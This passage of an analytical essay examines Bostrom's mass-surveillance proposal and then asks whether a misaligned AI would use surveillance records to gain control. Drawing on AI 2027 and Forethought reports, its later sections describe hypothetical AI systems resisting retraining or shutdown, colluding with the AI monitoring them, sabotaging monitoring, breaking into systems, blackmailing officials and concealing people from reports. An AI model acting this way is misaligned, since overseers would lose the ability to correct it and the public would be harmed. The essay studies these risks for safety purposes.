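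Bostrom therefore concludes that a general ability to survive such inventions would require real-time surveillance of everyone, in every country. He presents this as one consideration in favour of building the capacity and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that critics often miss this, and says Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions. The commenter is right that Bostrom does not endorse mass surveillance outright, but understates how far he goes. Bostrom also argues that waiting for a specific threat before building the system might be too late, because there might be only days of warning and the system would take years to build. A government might therefore build it in advance and keep it on standby.

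### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates the most intensive version with a device he calls the freedom tag, a name he chose for its Orwellian sound. Everybody wears one around the neck. It would work as follows:

1. Cameras pointing in several directions and microphones record the wearer's surroundings. The tag sends the encrypted video and sound to remote computers.
2. Software interprets them as they arrive, classifying what the wearer is doing, their hand movements and the objects nearby.
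3. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
5. If the wearer keeps refusing to stop, the police may make an arrest.

People could take the tag off only in places with enough built-in sensors, which would include most buildings and vehicles. The software would blur intimate parts of the body, and it could hide faces and names until investigators needed them. Other software and other people would watch the officers.

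The tag does most of the four tasks of control at once. A known person wears it on their body, so A. Novak could not leave it at home as she did her phone. Encrypting her messages would not protect her either, because the cameras would record her screen as she typed.

Bostrom suggests a cheaper version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. The state would have to identify those people in advance, which is the problem that tagging everyone was meant to solve.

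### What the tag would cost

Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to about $140, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. He does not break down the $140 or predict when the cost will fall that far.

In 2019 the world had about 7.7 billion people, so the total would have been $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion) and 0.8% after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries (about $135 trillion), so Bostrom's claim was correct only on the second measure. In 2026, with 8.3 billion people and output of roughly $120 trillion, the total is $1.16 trillion, or just under 1% even at market rates.

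In a poor country that produces $1,000 per person a year, $140 is 14% of output. Since Bostrom thinks that one unmonitored country could be enough to cause disaster, richer countries would have to pay for monitoring in the poorest ones. He also argues that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes, but gives no figures for the savings.

Whether $140 is realistic depends on how little of the watching people do. Suppose that wearers are awake for 16 hours a day, that officers cost an average of $10 an hour worldwide, and that a language model needs 100 tokens for each second of video and sound. At the November 2026 prices of two OpenAI models, the costs would be:

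| Who does the watching | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|
| One officer for each wearer, live | $58,400 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol watches everything | $4,205 |
| GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, watches everything | $210 |
| GPT-6 Luna watches the tenth of the recording that a simple filter selects | $21 |
| Officers spend ten minutes on one alert a month | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol reviews ten minutes of video for one alert a month | $1.44 |

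Having people watch the feeds live is impossible at any price, since each wearer would need almost three full-time officers. With a filter, the cheaper model and human review of alerts, the cost is $41 a year per wearer. That leaves about $100 of Bostrom's figure for the tags, data transmission, storage and police. The token rate is a guess and the cheaper model might miss a great deal, but Bostrom's figure no longer looks far-fetched. Monitoring video still costs much more than monitoring text, since a model could read a person's messages for about $1.46 a year.

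Replacing the officers with AI would save less than $19 per person, but a ruler would no longer depend on people who could refuse orders. Reviewing one alert a month for everybody would take 8.3 million officers. Automated review would also make error-prone software affordable. If the system raised a false alert about every person every day, human review would cost $608 per person per year and take about 250 million officers, so the government would have to fix the software. AI could review the same alerts for $44.

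### Would it stop an attacker?

Bostrom says the success of monitoring would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they can be told apart from innocent behaviour. The bomb made of household materials would be hard to stop on all three counts. An officer would have time to ask questions if it took an afternoon to build, but if it took ten minutes, it might go off while the officer was still watching the recording. The preparations could also look innocent, since someone who connects a battery to a piece of metal is usually repairing something.

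False positives are an even larger problem than in a search for political opponents, because attackers are rarer. If the system produced one false alert per person per month, there would be about 100 billion a year, or 12 million for each of the 8,300 potential attackers. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That would mean 830,000 innocent prisoners, so a system that caught every plotter could wrongly condemn at most one person in 10,000.

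The people who run the system could be attackers too. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, about eight of the 8.3 million officers would too, and they would know how the software works. Bostrom's proposal includes monitoring the officers, but someone must be able to change that monitoring.

An imperfect surveillance system could still be worthwhile against weapons that destroy one city at a time, because each attacker it stopped would save a city. But missing a few attackers would be almost as bad as missing them all if a single release of a pathogen were enough to cause a catastrophe.

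### Tyranny and free thought

Bostrom mentions most of the objections himself but says little about them because he considers them well known. Better means of social control could protect despots from rebellion. A world government could be a single point of failure. If people with a harmful ideology captured it, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Separate national systems would avoid that risk, but every one would have to work, and each would give its government the means to become a tyranny.

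Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic, and so reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. But he acknowledges that a well-run system might inspire other governments to build their own without the safeguards. He argues that even if the system did increase the risk of tyranny, that might be worth accepting.

The comparison can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the system prevents a devastation that would otherwise happen, and *t* the amount by which it raises the probability of lasting tyranny. Let *D* and *L* be how bad the devastation and the tyranny would be. Building the system is worthwhile when

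*pD* > *tL*.

If the tyranny would be half as bad as the devastation and *p* is 5%, the system is worth building as long as it raises the risk of tyranny by less than ten percentage points. Bostrom does not estimate any of these quantities, and his definition of devastation makes a small *L* hard to justify. A world that lost 15% of its people could recover, as Europe did from worse plagues, whereas a tyranny that could find every opponent might last indefinitely. Bostrom counts the permanent ruin of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, a category with a higher threshold than devastation.

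Monitoring could also damage free thought even without a tyrant. Bostrom thinks people who believed everything they said was on the record might become guarded and conventional, for fear of angry mobs or of hurting their job prospects. But he also suggests that less crime would let people trust one another more. The evidence on trust from East Germany and from Chinese students is mixed, and neither group wore microphones all day, as people would under the system he describes.

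Bostrom limits his argument to acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, so it does not justify suppressing ordinary political opposition. But very large majorities have condemned things that later generations accepted. Schneier gives the example of gay relationships.

### Protection without watching everyone

Bostrom would begin with several narrower measures. Governments could check the backgrounds of staff in some biology laboratories, track dangerous materials, and require suppliers to know their customers. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. Better air filters and earlier detection of outbreaks would limit the harm from any pathogen, whoever released it. He warns that such measures would work against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

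The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, offers two additions that do not require watching people. One is to map the technologies that might be possible and find the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. He compares this to a mechanic who knows which parts of a car are likely to fail. But a mechanic learns this from seeing many cars break down, and nobody has seen a civilisation do so. The map would also have Szilard's problem, because it would help anyone who wanted to build one of the worst weapons.

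Ćirković's other proposal is to reduce the number of people who want destruction by opposing totalitarianism, which he believes creates many of them. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. If he is right, universal monitoring could produce some of the attackers it was meant to catch. But a novel is poor evidence of how common this is, and on Bostrom's assumptions the number of attackers matters little. Doubling or halving it would change whether the world is devastated in only about 8% of cases.

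Nielsen is reluctant to accept a regime that saves the world by putting everyone "under Big Brother", but asks whether a surveillance system could be designed to protect liberty. He is struck that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi knew about most of its targets, yet has done little harm. He suggests using outside oversight, competition, and a division of work among bodies with different motives. Apple has probably done little harm partly because it sells phones and has no police or prisons. Governments have police and prisons, and they can buy or demand the data that companies collect.

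### Garfinkel's two dangers

Ben Garfinkel made a fuller case for better design in a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference. He described two bad futures. In one, surveillance oppresses people and weakens their political institutions. In the other, it fails to protect them from a weapon that small groups can make. Garfinkel argued that technology can weaken the trade-off that most debates assume, in which avoiding one danger means moving closer to the other. He said this would also make agreement easier between people who worry about different dangers.

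His model is a bomb-sniffing dog. A police officer who opens a bag sees everything in it, whereas an officer with a perfect dog learns only whether it contains a bomb. The bag's owner can also hear whether the dog barked, so the officer cannot easily lie about the result. Software could do the same for recordings by letting people see only the few that it flags. It could keep a log of every search, and inspectors could test one program's error rate more easily than the judgement of thousands of officers. Unlike an officer, a program would also not search the recordings to spy on a former partner.

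Police can even search records without collecting them. Suppose someone robs three banks and the police want to know which phones were near all three. Traditionally, they would obtain tens of thousands of records from the phone masts and compare them. Garfinkel cites a 2014 paper that shows how to find the numbers that appear on every list while revealing nothing about the others.

One way to do this is to disguise each entry twice, using a method that gives the same result in either order. Suppose two phone companies choose the secret numbers 3 and 7. Each company disguises an entry by raising it to the power of its secret number and keeping the remainder after dividing by 23. If the entry is 5, the first company gets 10, since 5³ = 125 = 5 × 23 + 10, and the second company turns the 10 into 14. If the second company starts instead, it turns 5 into 17, and the first turns 17 into 14. If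 5 is on both lists, it therefore becomes 14 on both, and the companies can find the match by comparing the disguised lists. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work backwards.

Garfinkel also cites a 2015 method that finds companies whose tax records contradict each other without revealing the rest of their accounts. He believed Estonia's government had used it. He also points to 2016 work by Joshua Kroll showing how an agency could prove to the public that it was still following an approved procedure without publishing the procedure's details, which might help criminals evade it.

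These methods work best for exact questions, such as whether a number appears on three lists. Whether somebody is building an unfamiliar weapon is much vaguer, and software could answer that only by interpreting everything the person does. The software must also be accurate, just as a sniffer dog must be, because officers will open many bags if the dog barks at one in ten.

### The next owner

Garfinkel's safeguards restrict what an honest operator sees, and they would have prevented some of the abuses by individual officers. They do much less to stop an operator who wants control. A search for phones that were near three bank robberies works equally well for three protest rallies. It would hide everyone who went to only one rally and show the police those who went to all three, who are the most likely to be organisers. Proof that an agency follows an approved procedure gives little protection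 once the agency's new leaders can approve a different procedure.

Bostrom suggests designing the system so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it. The key to the recordings might be split among a court, a parliament and a regulator. This would stop a rogue official, and probably a thief who had stolen only one part of the key. It would not stop a government that had taken over all three bodies, and that government would already have a surveillance system in place. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined home cameras that a state uses scrupulously for years, until they fall into the hands of people who would use them against the public.

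Universal monitoring may be the only way to prevent catastrophe, and those who argue for it may be sincere, but the builders' reasons would not restrict whoever controls the system later. Software that recognises someone assembling a bomb could be updated to recognise someone folding leaflets. Outsiders used Greek phone taps and Tehran's traffic cameras even while the original owners were still in charge. Later owners are restricted by what the equipment can do. For example, records of who ordered which DNA sequences would help to catch someone making a pathogen but would be nearly useless for finding the organisers of a strike.

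## Would an AI system seeking control need this infrastructure?

Some writers on AI safety worry that a misaligned AI could use existing phone records, cameras and databases for its own purposes. *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?*, a short introduction for newcomers, lists four researchers who work mainly on misaligned AI but still regard AI-run surveillance as one of the most serious near-term dangers. One of them, Buck Shlegeris, has called the risk of AI-enabled totalitarianism "at least 10% as important" as the risks he works on. But all four seem to have had human rulers in mind. The claim that an AI system would itself need surveillance infrastructure is less common and much harder to test.

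### The argument step by step

1. An AI system pursues a goal that its makers did not intend, and they would retrain it or switch it off if they found out.
2. The system is capable enough to work this out, so it has a reason to prevent them.
3. To prevent them, it needs to know who could stop it, where those people are and what they plan.
4. Phones, cameras and company databases already hold much of this information, and language models can interpret it cheaply.
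5. The system therefore does not have to build sensors of its own, and it can more easily control a society that keeps more records about its members.

The evidence on surveillance cannot settle whether AI systems will acquire such goals. The cases already described give good support to the claim about existing records. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the system must know about a whole population, because there may be only a few people who could stop it.

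*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. Safety researchers find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company, and somebody leaks their memo to the press. A committee of managers and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Two members voting the other way would have stopped it, so the people it most needed to know about were the ten committee members and a few worried researchers. An AI system that already did the company's daily work could monitor them through the company's own messages, and licence plate cameras would add little to that.

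An AI system seeking control would need to watch more people if the public learned that it was working against them. Anyone who could reach a power line or a data centre might then interfere with it, and the system, like a ruler, would have to find organised opposition among millions of strangers. Until then, its position is closer to that of a ruler's opponents. It survives mainly by going unnoticed, because the owners of the computers it runs on could switch them off in one night.

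### When people hand over the monitoring

An AI system could get access to surveillance records because people give it the job of reading them. *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?* summarises the view of Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI, that giving AI the task of maintaining control makes it easier to consolidate power and, in the limit, leads to authoritarianism. A ruler would no longer need analysts who might refuse orders, which was also Amodei's concern, but would depend on the AI system instead. A Stasi officer could compare the reports of two informants who did not know about each other, but a ruler with a single system reading everything would see only the names it reported.

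Take a country of 10 million people in which the system reads everyone's messages and reports 1,000 people a day. Officials can check those 1,000 and learn how many the system flagged wrongly, but they learn nothing about the people it left out. If it were concealing a group of 50, a random sample of 10,000 unreported people would include at least one of the group with a probability of only

1 − (1 − 50 / 10,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 4.9%.

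Checking that sample at an hour per person would take five analysts a year, and they would still have to recognise the person they were looking for when they reached the file.

A second AI system could cheaply reread everything. This is a much better check, provided that the two systems do not share a flaw or cooperate. In the *AI 2027* scenario, this kind of safeguard fails because OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to monitor its successor, Agent-5, and the two collude. Agent-5 later reaches an agreement with its Chinese rival at the expense of humans in both countries.

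*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, is mainly about people who use AI to seize power. It recommends that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers. It also considers conspirators who unknowingly rely on misaligned systems, which take power after the coup succeeds. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *AI-enabled coups*, thinks that any attempt at an AI-enabled coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because the conspirators would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to keep it in check.

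Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposed dropping the usual distinction between misuse, in which people do harm with AI, and misalignment. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) keeps the distinction and adds concentration of power as another kind of bad outcome, but acknowledges that these can occur together. Ngo's proposal fits delegated surveillance well, because a minister who wants to watch everybody and a misaligned AI that later runs the minister's system would need the same linked records and lack of outside checks. The safeguards are only partly the same, though, because courts can restrain a minister but a court order would not stop a system from quietly leaving names off a list.

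AI systems could gain control without anyone involved wanting a dictatorship. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that, by default, people will willingly give AI systems more and more power, even if engineers have learned to make the systems do what their users want. A police force with too few officers to check every alert takes a small step of this kind when it lets software decide which ones deserve an officer's time.

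### When the system gets in by itself

An AI system might also gain access to surveillance infrastructure without anyone's permission. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation, although using a system to control a population would take much more than breaking into it.

Unlike the intruders who tapped the Greek government's phones, an AI system with enough computers could run more copies of itself to interpret the records. But whoever pays for that much computing would see the bill. A system hiding from its owners would have to steal computing as well as data, or, like the human intruders, limit itself to a few targets and avoid acting openly on what it learned.

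Access is easier to get and keep with permission than by breaking in. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity because no human is as good at it. Agent-5 then becomes an adviser to most senior officials within a few months, and some of them talk to it for hours every day. Because they bring it their questions, it has little need to break into their files. This is the mildest form of the transfer claim, since the officials gave the information to an assistant that used it for its own purpose.

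### Where monitoring matters in the published scenarios

Agent-5 learns from OpenBrain's internal messages and email and becomes better at office politics than any group of people. It works out what evidence would make the committee stop the project and prevents that evidence from appearing. By the end of 2027 it knows nearly everything important that happens in the company and the American government. The story contains almost nothing about watching the public. Most people are content, because the economy is booming and the politicians Agent-5 advises are generous to those who lose their jobs.

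In the story, an AI system that Agent-5 and its Chinese rival designed together releases biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, and drones kill the survivors. This is not control as defined here, since almost nobody is left to control. Releasing a pathogen doesn't require knowing where each person is. Location data would help only in finding survivors, and the story's examples are people in bunkers and sailors on submarines, whom phone records and street cameras would mostly miss.

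*AI 2027* is weak evidence that a real system could take control without mass surveillance. Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose one path among many to be concrete, and they compare guessing such a system's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They also expected on average that events would take longer than in the story, and they have since moved their forecast later. The scenario does show that careful writers could imagine an AI takeover in which the decisive records were a company's email and officials' conversations.

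Forethought gives surveillance a larger role because the conspirators in its scenarios are humans, who have to deal with other people. It describes three dangers, all of which require AI far more capable than today's: officials could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that testers miss, and a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. In one example, a popular president deploys AI throughout the government with orders to put his directives first. Such systems would make it easier to monitor and target opponents, and might lead to a coup by those already in power.

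A coup by force depends less on records about the whole population. Forethought notes that some past coups needed only a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army stayed out. The plotters have to know what a few dozen commanders will do, which they would learn from informers inside the army. Records about the whole population become useful again after the coup, when the plotters have to prevent a resistance from forming. Forethought also expects that AI workers could make strikes ineffective. A ruler who does not need people's work has less to fear from a strike, and so less reason to look for its organisers, though the organisers could still turn to sabotage.

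| Scenario | Whose plans matter | Use of records about the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, the ending in which the race continues | Company managers, officials and military leaders | Almost none |
| Forethought, a head of state with loyal AI systems | Opposition politicians, journalists, judges, protest organisers | High throughout |
| Forethought, a coup by force | Army commanders | Low on the day, high afterwards |
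| Gradual disempowerment | Hardly anyone's, as people give up power willingly | Low, unless people try to take the power back |

### Buying the data, or winning without it

One objection is that a sufficiently capable system would get the information whatever precautions people took. A forum writer who urged AI safety researchers to take privacy more seriously concedes this point. He hopes that no database joining everything about everyone exists yet, but thinks a superintelligent AI could easily create one by setting up shell companies to buy from data providers or by breaking into their data centres. It could easily afford to buy the data at the price ICE appears to pay for Webloc.

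If he is right, keeping databases separate would only delay such a system. But a shell company can buy location records only if somebody collects them, so the objection does not show that the records are useless to an AI. If phones never sent their coordinates to a broker, the system would have to get that information some other way.

The same writer grants that privacy does little against an AI that sets out to kill people. A system able to design a pathogen, or to make itself indispensable to every government, could also gain power without tracking anyone's location. These possibilities count heavily against the claim that the most capable systems would need surveillance infrastructure. They don't refute the claim that it would make gaining control easier, because a system with several routes to power would presumably still prefer the easiest and safest.

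### Who would make the arrests

A commenter on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* objects that superior force has rarely been enough to govern people. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not establish stable government. The commenter adds that running a society takes the cooperation of many people, whose loyalty is hard to keep.

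American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had difficulty telling insurgents from everyone else, which can support the case for surveillance. But they collected fingerprints and iris scans from large numbers of people and still did not win either country over. Identifying someone does not reveal whom he will support next month, and arresting him may turn his relatives against the occupier.

An AI system might replace reluctant people with robots. Forethought quotes a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 once mass-produced, but says robots need significant technical progress before they match people at every task. In the scenario *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If output then doubled each year, the world would have about 32 million robots by mid-2030, or one for every 260 people. A robot working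 around the clock covers the hours of about four full-time employees, so this would be equivalent to one officer for every 65 people, close to the ratios of watchers to watched in East Germany and Xinjiang. However, most of the robots in the scenario are building factories, and robot production on this scale does not exist yet.

An AI system that ran a state's monitoring would not need robots at first. Officers in Xinjiang already visited people on the platform's instructions. If a misaligned AI had added names with plausible reasons, the visits would have looked the same. This makes delegated monitoring more worrying than a break-in, because an AI given the job would also have police acting on its instructions. Relying on police also limits what the AI can do for as long as its orders have to look reasonable to the people who carry them out.

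### Sensors that people could turn on the AI

Surveillance infrastructure could also help people notice what an AI system was doing. A system carrying out plans in the physical world has to rent computers, pay suppliers, hire people and have things delivered, and each of these leaves records. An AI chip and its share of the cooling use roughly as much electricity as an average American home. A hidden data centre with 10,000 chips would draw about as much power as 10,000 homes, which a utility company could hardly miss.

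Pervasive records could be a disadvantage to an AI system seeking control early on, when it depends on secrecy. A bank that reports unusual payments, or a cloud company that knows who its customers are, would be a greater danger to such a system than to a protest movement that meets in a church.

The advantage lasts only while people, or AI systems they can trust, interpret the records. In *AI 2027*, older systems read the newer ones' work and report anything suspicious to humans, until the newest system redesigns most of the monitoring and sabotages it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, warns in the comments on Ngo's essay *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* that everything might look fine to people because they had permanently lost the ability to see or affect what was really happening. A system that controlled the cameras, meters and databases could produce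 that situation by changing what officials saw on their screens. Ngo replies that powerful AI should also improve people's ability to steer events, and asks for reasons to think the harm would outweigh the benefit.

The records that would reveal an AI system seeking control mostly concern computing and spending. Governments could monitor data centres, large computing contracts and the activity logs of AI agents without tracking where people go. The objection is therefore a good reason to watch AI systems closely, but not to keep location records of the public.

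### Would personal data help an AI system steer people?

Some writers think personal data is dangerous mainly because it makes people easier to manipulate. The forum writer on privacy reasons that a manipulator needs a good simulation of the target, and that more data makes the simulation better. An AI system with everyone's messages might persuade people individually, which would leave it fewer opponents to find. Experiments on political persuasion have tested part of this claim by measuring whether language models change more minds when they are given information about the person.

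Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts of the University of Oxford built an application that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 information about each participant and had it write a political message tailored to them. In their randomised trial, GPT-4's messages were persuasive in general, but tailored messages had no statistically detectable advantage over untailored ones, according to the University of Oxford (2024). In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?*, Hackenburg suggested that tailoring written messages may not be very effective whoever does it, or that GPT-4 may have been bad at it. Models at the time could not reliably predict the opinions of narrow demographic groups, which a writer would need to know to tailor a message well.

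In a later and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 people discussed political issues with language models. They used 707 issues and 19 models, some of which they had trained specifically to persuade, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made. The table gives the main effects. The figures for training and prompting come from the abstract, the one for factual statements comes from The Decoder, and the rest come from a researcher's notes on the article, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*.

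| What the researchers changed | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Trained the model further to be persuasive | Up to 51% more |
| Changed the instructions in the prompt | Up to 27% more |
| Held a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 41% to 52% more |
| Added one more factual statement | About 0.3 percentage points |
| Personalised the conversation | 0.43 points on average, never more than 1 |
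| Combined the most persuasive settings | 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who disagreed at first |

Personalising a conversation increased persuasion about as much as adding one or two factual statements. The most effective instruction was to give people a lot of facts and evidence, whoever they were. That instruction also made the models less accurate. The share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%, and about 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive setting. This loss of accuracy would not deter a manipulator who did not care about the truth. Between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

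*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Language models can therefore influence opinion on a large scale, and an AI system seems able to exert most of that influence without knowing anything about the people it is talking to.

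Surveillance data could still help an AI system manipulate particular people. Participants in a survey experiment reveal a few facts about themselves and talk to a stranger about politics for a few minutes. An AI system with access to years of someone's messages would know whom they trust, what worries them and when they are about to make a decision, and the models in these experiments had nothing like that information. Changing the average opinion of a million voters is also a different task from getting one official to sign a document.

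In the story by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying very well, helped by knowing what a particular senator wants. They do not assume that a superintelligent system could talk anyone into anything, and they think the story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at this than a typical lobbyist. Personal data can also be used to coerce people. Members of Unit 8200 said that stored calls had helped them blackmail people, and in the story Agent-5 might blackmail an especially stubborn official, but only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out. Neither lobbying nor blackmail requires records about everyone, but a system that kept such records would already have information it could use on anyone who later became important.

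### How capable the system would have to be

No experiment has tested the whole argument, and a realistic test would be unacceptable because it would mean letting an AI system try to control real people. Researchers have tested only separate abilities, such as identifying anonymous writers and persuading people. Whether a system could combine these abilities for months against people trying to stop it is a matter of judgement.

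The argument is most plausible for AI systems of intermediate ability. A system that makes frequent mistakes would probably be detected before it could use the records. A system far beyond human ability in every field might gain control without them. Existing infrastructure could determine whether a system between these extremes succeeds, if it can reliably read and link a whole population's records but cannot yet build its own sensors, weapons or robots and still depends on human institutions to act.

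In an invented example, surveillance records raise a weak AI system's chance of gaining control from zero to 0.1%, an intermediate system's from 5% to 15%, and a very strong system's from 95% to 96%. Removing the records would then reduce that chance by ten percentage points for the intermediate system and by one point or less for the others. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the benefit of removing the records depends on how much they raise a system's chance of gaining control, and it could be small even where the danger is greatest.

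Intermediate systems might not exist for long. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a company has an AI system that writes code better than any person in March 2027. About 15 months later, by the middle of 2028, its successor is far ahead of human geniuses in every field. By comparison, Congress has spent five years considering bills to stop agencies from buying location records and has not enacted one.
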